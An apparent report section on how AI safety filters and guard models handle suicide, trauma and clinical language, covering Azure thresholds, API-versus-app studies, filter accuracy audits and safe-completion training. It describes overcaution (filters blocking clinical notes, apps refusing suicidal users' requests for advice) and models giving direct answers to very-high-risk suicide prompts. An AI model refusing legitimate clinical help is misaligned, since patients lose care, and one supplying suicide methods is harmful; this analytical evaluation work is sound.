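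The guard models freely available in 2024 were much worse at detecting disguised harmful requests than direct ones. They can also handle nuance poorly. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* warns that ShieldGemma 2, the image version of its guard model, is "highly sensitive" to how the user describes the safety rules.

Both model families are still available, but buyers need to check which version they are getting. Saltz and Leibowicz's survey cited Meta's documentation for Llama Guard 3, although Meta had released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025. Google's *ShieldGemma* page, last updated in January 2026, lists ShieldGemma 1 for text and ShieldGemma 2 for images. According to Google's *ShieldGemma-9b* listing, the text version works in English and covers sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate and harassment. It therefore has no separate category for self-harm. The image version covers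 sexual content, violence and dangerous content, according to *ShieldGemma 2* (2025).

The newest kind of filter applies a policy that the institution supplies each time it runs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) introduced two such models, which take a written policy and a piece of text and return a label with the reasoning behind it. A hospital's policy could allow a record of a patient's suicidal thoughts but prohibit instructions for suicide. If clinicians objected to the wording, the hospital could change it the same day without training a new model. OpenAI trained an earlier, internal version of the tool by rewarding it when its labels matched those of human experts applying the same policy.

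That flexibility does not guarantee accuracy. On an OpenAI test with several policies at once, the larger model was right 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. An answer counted as right only if the model labelled the item correctly under every policy. TechInformed reports that OpenAI cautions that classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. Both open-weight models handle only text and remain free to download. In March 2026 OpenAI added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

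### How Azure turns a clinical sentence into a decision

Azure's own filter is a moderation service that rates text as safe, low, medium or high severity in each of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). The customer sets a threshold for each category, and the filter blocks text at or above it. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* gives the default threshold as medium for every category, in both prompts and outputs.

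Suppose a doctor asks an AI scribe to tidy up this sentence: "Her partner hit her last week, she has often wished she were dead since then, and she has lost interest in sex since starting sertraline." Microsoft's published definitions for each level could give the following result.

| Category | Severity | Reason | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Safe | No attack on a group or person | Medium | Pass |
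| Sexual | Low | A sexual problem, described clinically | Medium | Pass |
| Violence | Low | Personal experience of violence, without violent intent | Medium | Pass |
| Self-harm | Medium | A wish to be dead | Medium | Block |

The filter blocks the whole prompt if even one category reaches its threshold, so the doctor gets no tidied sentence. The sentence would pass if an administrator raised the self-harm threshold to high. With all the thresholds set to low, three categories would block it.

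These levels are based on Microsoft's definitions, and the classifier might assign different ones, partly because the definitions overlap. Microsoft lists personal experiences of self-harm at both the low and medium levels, and counts medical uses of self-harm terms as safe. A reasonable person could therefore rate the doctor's sentence as safe, low or medium, and that rating determines whether the scribe works.

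The doctor probably cannot change the thresholds, because that takes an administrator with the role of Foundry Account Owner or higher in Microsoft Foundry, the platform where customers manage their models. If the scribe runs on a supplier's Azure account, the administrator works for the supplier. Any customer's administrator can set each threshold to low, medium or high, separately for prompts and outputs. Turning a filter off, or having it label text without blocking any, requires Microsoft's approval. According to *Configure content filters*, only "managed customers" can apply, and it is not currently possible to become one.

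Microsoft places detailed descriptions of rape at the high severity level, which even the most permissive setting blocks unless a customer has special approval. Azure could therefore reject the interview transcripts that a university studying sexual violence most needs to analyse.

Microsoft's documentation also contains a mistake that can mislead administrators. The page of severity definitions and the overview of guardrails both describe a low threshold as "least restrictive" and a high one as "most restrictive". These labels are backwards because, according to the same pages, a low threshold flags everything from low severity upwards and a high one flags only the most severe content. *Configure content filters* labels them correctly. An administrator who picks "high" for maximum protection will get the least protection available without approval.

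A model's filter settings may not apply, either. If a developer builds an agent (a program that uses the model to carry out tasks) and gives it its own filter settings, these replace the model's. A program can also specify a different filter configuration for a single text request. To find out why Azure blocked a note, the hospital needs the settings used for that request.

### Five models, 30 prompts, two ways in

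A filter is only one of the differences between using a model through an API and through its app. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much that choice affects responses. On 9–11 March 2026 they sent each of 30 suicide-related prompts to five models, 100 times through the public web app and 100 times through an API, for a total of 30,000 responses. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists had earlier rated how risky it would be to answer each prompt, from very low to very high.

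The researchers counted a response as direct if it gave specific information or guidance on the question. They did not count refusals, deflections or general safety messages as direct. GPT-4o mini classified the responses, and its labels matched those of human coders for 96.3% of a sample of 300. The table shows the share of direct responses to all the prompts and to the six very-high-risk prompts. The percentages for individual models are calculated from the study's counts for each prompt.

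| Model | All prompts: API | All prompts: app | Very high risk: API | Very high risk: app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 66.7% | 62.5% | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 87.5% | 68.8% | 48.2% | 0% |
| Gemini (3 Flash Preview) | 71.0% | 76.7% | 15.8% | 14.3% |
| Grok (4.1 Fast) | 81.7% | 47.3% | 43.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama (4 Scout) | 80.0% | 55.5% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| All five | 77.4% | 62.2% | 24.8% | 4.6% |

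The gap was also wide for high-risk prompts, the next level down, where 80.1% of API responses were direct, compared with 48.4% of app responses. It nearly disappeared for questions about suicide statistics and policy, which both almost always answered.

Apps were not always safer than APIs. Gemini was slightly more direct in its app overall, and ChatGPT's app answered more of the very-high-risk prompts than its API did, though both figures were low. The results also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Through the APIs, all 743 direct answers to the six very-high-risk prompts came from just three of those prompts.

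A direct answer can be appropriate. Two of the prompts asked for advice about suicidal thoughts, and a good reply to them would count as direct. Grok answered them directly all 200 times through the API and never in its app, so the app's safeguards seem to have removed helpful replies along with dangerous ones. Among direct answers to prompts at the top two risk levels, 73.9% of those from apps mentioned a crisis service or mental health professional, compared with 64.4% of those from APIs.

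The study cannot show which layer caused the differences. The apps may have had extra filters, different standing instructions or both, and OpenAI and Meta do not publish the instructions they use. The API results may also reflect filtering. Cantor and colleagues reached GPT-5.3 and Grok through Azure and describe the API calls as using default settings "without additional safety layers", but Azure's default settings normally include its content filter. That filter might explain some of GPT-5.3's caution, although Grok, also reached through Azure, answered 43% of the very-high-risk prompts.

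Each prompt was a single message in English, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the exact percentages are unlikely to hold now. But companies can still add or remove safeguards in an app without doing so in the API.

A hospital that builds a patient chatbot on an API therefore cannot count on the protections its staff saw in the app. Cantor and colleagues suggest that developers add their own screening for crisis content, rules for high-risk requests and a route to human help, but they question whether small developers have the clinical expertise to do this well. They used no standing instructions in their API tests, and they expect results for products that have them to fall somewhere between those for the API and the app. The hospital would have to test its finished chatbot, with its instructions and filters in place, to find out where it falls, and repeat the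 test whenever the supplier changes the model. The test should include requests for help as well as dangerous questions, because a chatbot that refuses to talk to suicidal patients could otherwise pass.

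## How well filters read health and trauma language

Language models have for some time been good at recognising what a message is about. *Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics* (Wen, Crowe and colleagues, 2025) tested five models available in 2024 on messages about subjects such as suicide, sexual assault and grief, mixed with ordinary ones. The best model, GPT-4o, sorted them correctly 99.5% of the time. A clinic also needs its filter to recognise who needs urgent help, which is harder. A woman describing a suicide attempt in 2009 and a woman planning one tonight are both writing about suicide, but only the second needs urgent help.

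### Why general filters misread this language

General guard models mostly learn to detect sensitive topics, according to *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026), a study from the health company Sword Health. They therefore often mistake a past event, or a story about somebody else, for a current danger. Figures of speech such as "I'm drowning in work" cause similar mistakes. Farinhas and colleagues worked with clinical psychologists to define safe messages, which include such metaphors, symptoms of depression without suicidal thoughts, and accounts of past trauma with no sign of present risk.

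People in danger may use none of the words a filter has learned. One of the simulated crisis messages in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reads, "I feel like I'm always walking on eggshells when he's around". The message suggests abuse but contains no violent word for a filter to match.

A filter cannot judge other messages from their wording. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats". An adult stranger might send this to a 13-year-old as part of grooming, and her older sister might send it while planning a surprise present. A filter that scores one message at a time, as Azure's harm filters do, has to give both the same score.

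Specialist vocabulary can also hide harm. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset, so a question about concealing one may be about fraud. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also gives a medical example, in which someone asks how to give a product made for intravenous use by a different, dangerous route. The request looks like a routine nursing question to a reader without medical training.

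### The audit of 258 counselling transcripts

In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (May 2026) ran three moderation systems (OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma) on transcripts of real counselling. Earlier researchers had rated 154 of the transcripts as high quality because the counsellor showed empathy and focused on the client's point of view. They rated the other 104 as low quality because the counsellor mostly gave orders or potentially harmful advice.

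To decide what the systems should flag, two of the researchers labelled transcripts for harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence, using OpenAI's definitions. Both labelled the first 25 low-quality transcripts and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. After discussing their criteria further, they divided the remaining 233 transcripts between them, so only one person labelled each. The kappa does not measure how well the two would have agreed on the high-quality sessions.

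Kim and colleagues ran each system five times on every transcript and took the majority result. OpenAI's service flagged 2% as unsafe, ShieldGemma 1% and Llama Guard 28%. About nine in ten of Llama Guard's flags fell under "Specialized Advice", which covers financial, medical or legal advice. Giving advice is a normal part of counselling, though the category may suit a general chatbot whose owner doesn't want it to act as a doctor. Without those flags, Llama Guard's rate would have been about 3%, close to OpenAI's. The large difference between the systems therefore came mostly from their written policies, and is weak evidence of how well each one interpreted the conversations.

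Kim and colleagues initially worried that filters would over-block counselling clients, who talk about painful things. Two of the three systems let through nearly all of what clients said, which suggests little over-blocking. But based on a different measure, Kim and colleagues concluded that the systems flag too little.

### Two targets and the missing false alarm rates

The paper's opening question is whether moderation systems flag sensitive content in therapy, but its accuracy table measures a different task, which is detecting toxic or inappropriate replies by counsellors. A client who says he pushed his sister has mentioned violence, but the counsellor may be handling it well. A counsellor who tells a widow to stop feeling sorry for herself has done harm without writing anything that OpenAI's categories cover. Low recall on such replies is a good reason not to rely on these systems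 to supervise human or AI counsellors, but it is weak evidence that they fail at what they were designed to do.

The table gives recall and balanced accuracy, but no false alarm rates. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of acceptable items that a system does not flag, so the false alarm rate is 1 + recall − 2 × balanced accuracy. For OpenAI's service, that is 1 + 0.086 − 1.052, or about 3%. The last two columns below apply each system's rates to 1,000 hypothetical replies, 100 of them harmful.

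| System | Recall | Balanced accuracy | False alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0.086 | 0.526 | 3% | 9 | 31 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.029 | 0.514 | 0% | 3 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.343 | 0.509 | 33% | 34 | 293 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 0.514 | 0.582 | 35% | 51 | 315 |

Llama Guard flagged 34% of the harmful replies and 33% of the acceptable ones, so it did hardly better than flagging a third of all replies at random. Kim and colleagues trained the fourth system, a small Mistral model, on examples of good and bad answers to mental health questions. Its recall of 51% was the highest, but it also flagged more than a third of the acceptable replies. In the imaginary thousand, a supervisor would have to read six false flags for every correct one.

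The extra training helped. The Mistral model found many more harmful replies than Llama Guard, with only slightly more false alarms. It found six times as many as OpenAI's service, but with ten times the false alarms. Kim and colleagues say that even this model is not ready for use in mental health care, and its false alarm rate strengthens their case.

The flag rates and the accuracy table also cannot be based on the same set of judgements. Because every item is either harmful or acceptable, a system's overall flag rate must fall between its recall and its false alarm rate. Llama Guard's should therefore be between 33% and 34%, but the reported rate is 28%. OpenAI's should be between 3% and 9%, but the reported rate is 2%. There may also have been as few as 35 harmful replies, since three of the four recalls match 1, 12 and 18 out of 35.

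### Harm hidden in medical terms

Choi and colleagues, from the Korean university KAIST and KakaoBank, built a guard model called ExpGuard for finance, medicine and law. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia, 1,012 of them medical, and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts around them. Three other models labelled each item, and the researchers kept it only if at least two chose the same category of harm. The finished collection has 58,928 items, including a test set of 2,275 (771 of them medical).

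The table shows F1 scores out of 100 on the medical part of the test.

| System | Medical prompts | Medical replies |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI moderation | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Azure | 21.7 | 4.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 38.5 | 20.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.1 | 81.9 |
| WildGuard | 81.0 | 62.8 |
| ExpGuard | 91.2 | 86.2 |

Scores near zero mean that Perspective and OpenAI's service missed almost all the harmful content. This is partly because ExpGuard's list of harms includes unqualified professional advice and misinformation, which the two services are not designed to detect. The result still matters to a hospital that wants to catch dangerous medical advice, because a general moderation service probably won't catch it.

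Choi and colleagues retrained ExpGuard without the specialist examples to measure their effect. Its F1 score for prompts across the three fields fell from 93.3 to 85.3, close to WildGuard's score, while its score for replies fell only from 92.7 to 92.0. The specialist data therefore helped the model recognise dangerous questions much more than dangerous answers, perhaps because an answer states explicitly what the jargon in the question only implies.

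ExpGuard also had an advantage because its training and test items came from the same process. Experts checked only the financial labels, where they agreed closely with the three models (kappa 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for replies), so no doctor checked the medical labels. The prompts are synthetic and in English, and Choi and colleagues designed the test mainly to reveal missed harm. A high score therefore does not show that ExpGuard would avoid flagging a rape survivor's medical history.

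A single test result can mislead a buyer, because the same product can score much better on a different test. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that small versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries. Llama Guard wrongly blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical queries, and ShieldGemma 1.3%. Yet a ShieldGemma model more than four times larger scored 38.5 on ExpGuard's medical prompts. The most likely explanation is that ExpGuard's prompts obscure the danger with technical terms, while the other benchmark's queries state it more openly.

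### A filter built for psychiatric crises

Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for the health technology company Verily, built a filter to detect mental health crises. It uses a GPT model with detailed clinical instructions, first to decide whether a message shows a crisis and then to assign it to categories such as suicide, self-harm, psychosis, abuse, neglect, eating disorders, substance misuse and violence towards others.

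The researchers tested it on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises, and on 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from a safety data set published by NVIDIA. Clinicians checked the labels in both sets. For comparison, the researchers also ran OpenAI's moderation service and NVIDIA's NeMo guard model.

| Filter | Simulated: recall | Simulated: false alarms | NVIDIA set: recall | NVIDIA set: false alarms |
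|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 0.8% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI moderation | 41.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% | 10.1% |
| NVIDIA NeMo | 75.9% | 24.4% | 90.7% | 11.4% |

OpenAI's service missed 523 of the 900 simulated crises, a recall of 42%. Recall ranged from under 10% to 92% depending on the type of crisis. Nelson and colleagues expected recall to vary because the service has no categories for some of the problems they included. On the NVIDIA messages, which concern suicide and self-harm, its recall was 88%. Its main weakness was therefore the missing categories. The service is unsuitable for a clinic that wants to catch psychosis or neglect, but its result for suicide is much less alarming than the 42% suggests.

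Verily's false alarm rate rose from 0.8% on the simulated set to 14.1% on the NVIDIA set, probably largely because the harmless messages were different. Those in the simulated set were about topics such as appointments, insurance, laboratory results and diet, which are easy to tell apart from a suicidal crisis. The NVIDIA set is probably closer to the distinction a clinic needs to make, although NVIDIA had trained its own filter on some of the same messages.

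The difference becomes very large when crises are rare. Nelson and colleagues calculated that if 2% of messages were crises, 72% of the Verily filter's flags would be correct at the rates from the simulated set. With the rates from the NVIDIA set, the same calculation gives 12%. At those rates, the filter would find 196 of the 200 crises in 10,000 messages and raise nearly 1,400 false alarms. The researchers conclude that people should review the alerts, which seems right but requires employing reviewers.

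Each message stood alone and was in English, and 91% of the simulated crises were explicit. Indirect language is harder to detect. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes an open model, released in July 2026, that checks whether a chatbot's reply encourages or assists suicide. Its F1 score was 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples, but its recall was about 0.89 on a smaller set that people wrote to be indirect or coded. That recall is good for a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, but it means the model missed about one in nine of the harmful examples in that set, which a person would also be most likely to overlook.

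### Labelling a crisis and answering one

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026, *JMIR Mental Health*) tested how well models label a crisis and how well they respond to one. The study defined six types of crisis: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking. Its 2,046 test messages came from 12 public data sets of counselling sessions, forum posts and chatbot conversations.

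Four experts first labelled a separate set of 206 messages. The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.55, while GPT-4o mini's average kappa with the experts was 0.65. A labeller that stays close to the majority view can agree with each expert more than the experts agree with one another, so the higher figure does not show that the model is a better judge. The experts disagreed most about anxiety. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled it as no crisis about half the time.

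GPT-4o mini then labelled the test messages, and five models from 2024 and 2025 answered each one three times. GPT-4o mini also scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using a guide written by the experts. Across all the messages, the share of harmful replies ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast. But 60% of the messages showed no crisis, which lowers these overall shares. For messages about self-harm, 17.5% of Grok 4 Fast's replies were harmful (about 73 out of 417). The share was 4.8% for Llama 4 Scout, 2.9% for GPT-4o mini, 1.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 and at most 1.2% for GPT-5 nano.

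The models struggled most when people asked for dangerous information without saying why. They often gave neutral, factual answers, even though a model could label the same messages as signs of a crisis. Better detection would not have helped in those cases unless the system used the label to change the reply. The scores are approximate because GPT-4o mini's ratings were within one point of the human raters' 84% of the time, while the two humans were within one point of each other 95% of the time. The models also received no earlier conversation, so the study did not test how they handle distress that builds gradually.

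How a developer words a question can also affect a model's judgement. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether mental health chatbots had followed clinicians' rules. The model marked 55 of 65 replies that already included a crisis resource as needing one. When the researchers asked only whether a resource was present, the same model detected one in 54 of those 55. The researchers had hoped that applying fixed rules to such extracted facts would work better, but this produced a false crisis alarm rate of 48.1%, compared with 28.4% for the model's own judgement.

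### Languages other than English

Most of these tests used only English. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, using hate speech written or checked by native speakers. The systems had to separate hateful statements that contain no slurs or swearing from harmless text that resembles hate, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. Systems did reliably worse than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where native speakers called 55% of the harmless examples hateful.

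The table shows results for the two strongest systems in four of the languages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless text flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| German | 15.9% | 31.0% | 5.5% | 65.4% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

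Both systems raised the fewest false alarms in Hindi because they flagged less of everything in that language, including hate. Larger models did not solve this. In nine of the languages, they were much better than a small version of Qwen3Guard at ranking hateful text above harmless text, but in Arabic and romanised Hindi they stayed close to chance.

These systems normally judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech, so the percentages would not carry over to a clinic. The pattern is still a concern for a clinic whose patients type Hindi on an English keyboard. Other recent work on general safety also found weaknesses in languages other than English. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that many guard models lost 15 to 35 points of F1 between one multilingual test and a harder one, and that models often fail to flag unsafe prompts that are not in English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test based on African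 languages, found that every family of models scored highest in English, up to 98.6 out of 100. It warns that such scores overstate how safe the models are in other languages.

However, English is not always the safest language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined 1.9 million chatbot responses to harmful requests and found that 22 of 61 model configurations were easier to misuse in English than in languages with little training data. The study covers the models' own refusals, and a separate filter may behave differently. A hospital still has to test in the languages its patients use, because it cannot safely predict those results from the English score.

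### What better training data can fix

Filters seem to handle some languages poorly partly because they lack training data in them. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard model trained on English and ten Indian languages. Its F1 score for user prompts was 0.891 in English and averaged 0.879 in the others. But adding a language to the training data is not always enough. PolyGuard was trained on both Arabic and Hindi and still did badly in them. Classifiers also over-flag African American English, even though English has the most training data of any language, so the content of the training examples matters as well as their number.

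Better data can also help filters cover missing categories and technical terms, as the Verily filter and ExpGuard show. It can probably help them distinguish a past suicide attempt from a present plan when the message makes the timing clear, but it cannot supply facts missing from the text.

The system already has some of those facts, and the developer only has to pass them to the filter. *MindGuard*'s classifiers receive all the earlier messages along with the latest one. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes Ash, a mental health chatbot with a separate suicide-risk classifier that checks the user's text but has no access to the chatbot's replies. This separation is a sensible precaution because it prevents the chatbot's errors from affecting the classifier's results. But if the chatbot asks whether a user is thinking about suicide and the user types "yes", a filter that receives only the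 user's text lacks the question needed to interpret the answer. The Mila model has the opposite gap. It checks single replies from the chatbot, and "that sounds like a good plan" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the plan.

A chatbot also usually cannot verify that the person asking about an overdose is a nurse, or that the person asking a child to keep a secret is the child's sister. Giving filters more context would help in some of these cases, but Sabadin and colleagues point out that it would also expose more ordinary private conversation to analysis. A patient might reasonably object if a filter checked her medical record before letting her ask about sleeping pills.

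Clinicians disagree about risk as well as about what makes a good reply, so seeing the full conversation does not remove every doubt. To test *MindGuard*, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three others labelled 1,134 of the patients' messages with all the earlier messages visible. The three agreed unanimously on 94.4% of the messages, mostly because so many were plainly safe. They disagreed on about 64, more than the roughly 42 that the majority labelled unsafe.

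## Refusal, safe completion and referral: what follows detection

When a system detects that a person may be suicidal, its developer can have it block the message, refuse, show a warning, give a safe completion, refer the person to a crisis service or hand the conversation over to a human. A safe completion gives as much help as is safe and leaves out only the dangerous part.

### Six responses to one disclosure

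Take again the woman who writes that she has barely eaten since her brother's suicide and sometimes wishes she would not wake up.

| Response | What she would get |
|---|---|
| Block | An error, a blank screen or a standard notice, because a filter stopped her message or the reply |
| Refusal | A sentence or two stating that the model cannot help with this, perhaps with an apology |
| Warning | A notice that the conversation concerns suicide, with or without an answer below it |
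| Safe completion | A reply that responds to her grief, asks directly whether she is thinking of suicide, and offers some help with eating |
| Crisis referral | The number of a helpline or emergency service, or encouragement to call someone she trusts |
| Handover | A counsellor or nurse who joins the chat or phones her |

She asks for nothing dangerous, so a safe completion would omit nothing and would be the same as a good ordinary answer. The two would differ only if she later asked for a method.

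After a referral, the woman has to make the call herself, possibly when she is least able to, whereas in a handover somebody contacts her. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that offered handovers, so for general chatbots they are still mostly an idea.

Blocks give the user the least information. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. In 2% of cases, an API error showed that a safety filter had blocked the request, which they describe as "in some ways a maximally bare refusal". When the models themselves declined, most of the models gave moral reasons, such as harm or illegality, more often than they cited their rules or a lack of ability. Moral disapproval may be reasonable towards someone who wants help to hurt another person, but someone who has just admitted to wanting to die could easily take it as blame. Li and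 colleagues warn that it may make users in sensitive situations feel ashamed. However, they tested harmful requests, so their results do not show how often models respond with moral disapproval when people disclose suicidal thoughts.

Many chatbot replies combine several responses, such as declining one part of a request, acknowledging the person's distress and giving a helpline number. Researchers disagree about whether to call such a reply a refusal, which makes their findings hard to compare. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats a reply as a refusal if it does not engage in the way a user would expect from the context, even if it politely changes the subject. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) counts a referral as a refusal only if it replaces a real response to what the person wrote.

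### Disclosing distress and asking for instructions

The woman's message is a disclosure of how she feels, and she may want sympathy, advice or just somewhere to say it. A request for instructions is different because a full answer could help somebody die. A system that reacts only to the subject of suicide will treat the two alike.

A person can also disclose distress and ask for instructions in the same message. The system should then withhold the instructions but keep talking about the distress. Goel and colleagues argue for a firm limit on instructions that does not extend to the disclosure around them. Similarly, a crisis volunteer would not explain a method to a caller who asked for one, but would stay on the line.

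OpenAI's stated policy follows the same division. According to *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift to supportive language. If someone writes that they want to hurt themselves, ChatGPT should acknowledge their feelings and steer them towards help. Separate classifiers block replies that go against this training, with stricter rules for minors and people who are not logged in.

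OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) also scores the two cases separately. On its test of replies to self-harm intent, GPT-5's score rose from 0.874 in the August version to 0.933 in the October version, where higher is better. OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so the October score does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled 7% of such conversations. Separate scores are still useful because a model could withhold every method but also turn away everyone who needs to talk, and a single self-harm score could hide that failure.

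Sometimes only the earlier conversation shows which case a message belongs to. A question about sleeping tablets is routine from most people, but it could be dangerous to answer in full if the woman asks it an hour after her first message. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to use earlier signs of distress so that it can refuse the ambiguous request, calm the conversation and guide the person towards support. The risk is that the woman only wants to sleep and is refused help. A good reply could ask how she is and whether she is safe, suggest that a pharmacist or doctor advise her on the tablets, and still talk about her sleep.

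### What chatbots did in 2024

In early 2024, chatbots mostly answered suicide-related queries with sympathy and little else. For *The Goldilocks Zone*, researchers entered ten queries three times each into five tools between February and May 2024, and two clinical psychologists coded the 150 replies. Of these, 79% had a supportive tone, but only 24% included a crisis hotline number and 11% asked a follow-up question. Six replies (4%) contained anything from evidence-based suicide prevention, such as advice on making a safety plan, which lists a person's warning signs and ways of coping.

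ChatGPT was supportive in 29 of its 30 replies and Gemini in only six, but Gemini almost always gave a hotline number and ChatGPT never did. A person in distress would want both support and a number, and nothing about the technology prevented the tools from giving both.

Harmful content appeared in eight replies, all from Microsoft's Copilot in the Bing search engine and mostly in the links below the text. In one case the text was a refusal to give any information, but the links led to some. The researchers concluded that developers were too conservative, and suspected that legal liability and early public failures had made companies cautious.

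### How safe completion is trained

Much of that caution came from refusal training, in which developers sort prompts into safe and unsafe and reward the model for answering the safe ones and declining the unsafe ones. The model learns to classify requests, above all by the intention behind them. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, show how fragile this can be. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, two prompts asking for the same technical details about igniting a firework material. One sounded like an engineering exercise and the other a little more suspicious. The model answered the first in full and refused the second outright, so it gave out risky detail and also turned away a request that might have been innocent.

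In safe-completion training, developers judge the safety of the model's reply instead of the user's request. In the first of two stages, the developer gives a reasoning model prompts on a sensitive subject, along with the written safety policy for that subject, and has it work through the policy before answering. A second model, also given the policy, removes unsafe answers. The developer then trains the new model on the original prompts, the reasoning and the remaining answers, but without the policy, so the model has to learn to apply it from memory. The model learns to choose between three kinds of reply: a direct answer if the request is harmless, high-level guidance without usable detail if the subject is restricted, and a polite refusal with reasons and alternatives if no part of the request is safe to fulfil.

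In the second stage, the model writes replies and two scoring models rate each one between 0 and 1. One rates safety (*s*), with lower marks for worse violations of the policy. The other rates helpfulness (*h*), and it gives credit for indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a useful alternative, as well as for doing what the user asked. The reward is the product of the two:

*r* = *h* × *s*

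These invented scores show what the formula encourages when someone asks for dangerous detail.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Reasons, general information and safe alternatives | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| The same, with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A bare refusal would get full marks under refusal training, but here it scores almost nothing, and the model does much better by finding something safe to offer. The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores, since a small safety violation can raise the overall score if it makes the reply more helpful. How often this happens depends on how steeply the safety score falls. In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues found slightly more unsafe replies to malicious requests about illegal activity, though they think the extra failures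 were probably mild.

They compared the two methods on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. One comparison used two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this training. The other used o3 and GPT-5, which differ in many other ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of safe completion. People also compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without knowing which model had written each reply. The table gives their judgments.

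| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Smaller model, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe completion) | 90% | 56% |

Helpfulness improved greatly, and safety improved slightly. Unsafe replies also became less harmful. On prompts about biological dangers, automated grading rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

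The paper's automated helpfulness scores are less convincing for malicious requests, where safe completion added more than a point on a four-point scale. Unlike the human comparisons, this scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark by definition, so any model that adds safety advice will score higher, even if no one wants the advice.

These results make safe completion a promising approach to suicidal conversations, but none of the tests covered suicide. The prompts concerned illegal activity, erotic content, hate speech and private information. The paper's policy for a user who announces an intention to harm is to disengage politely, which may be appropriate when someone wants to blow up a building but would be a poor way to treat a suicidal person.

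OpenAI has nonetheless written safe completion into its general rules. The April 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, named categories of instruction that required "refusal or extra caution". The October 2025 version changed the phrase to "refusal or safe completion".

### Making refusals more supportive

Other researchers have kept the refusal and tried to improve it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that doesn't change which requests are refused but steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) built refusals from techniques that counsellors and crisis workers use. Each has four parts: a clear but supportive refusal, a brief calming or self-help step, a referral and a short, kind closing.

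They first put these instructions in the system prompt of an open model, Qwen 3.5 27B, and tested it on 500 prompts about suicide, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. Its score for refusal quality rose from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100. Two of the four criteria were whether the reply used a psychological technique and whether it referred the user elsewhere, and the instructions had told the model to do both. The score therefore measures how well the model followed the instructions at least as much as whether its replies would help users.

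The researchers also trained the model to refuse and refer, using about 7,000 examples. It did so almost every time, but its replies were less relevant to what the user had written, and it did not generalise well to other kinds of prompt. A likely reason is that all the examples drew on just 14 handwritten replies, which a model trained on them will tend to repeat.

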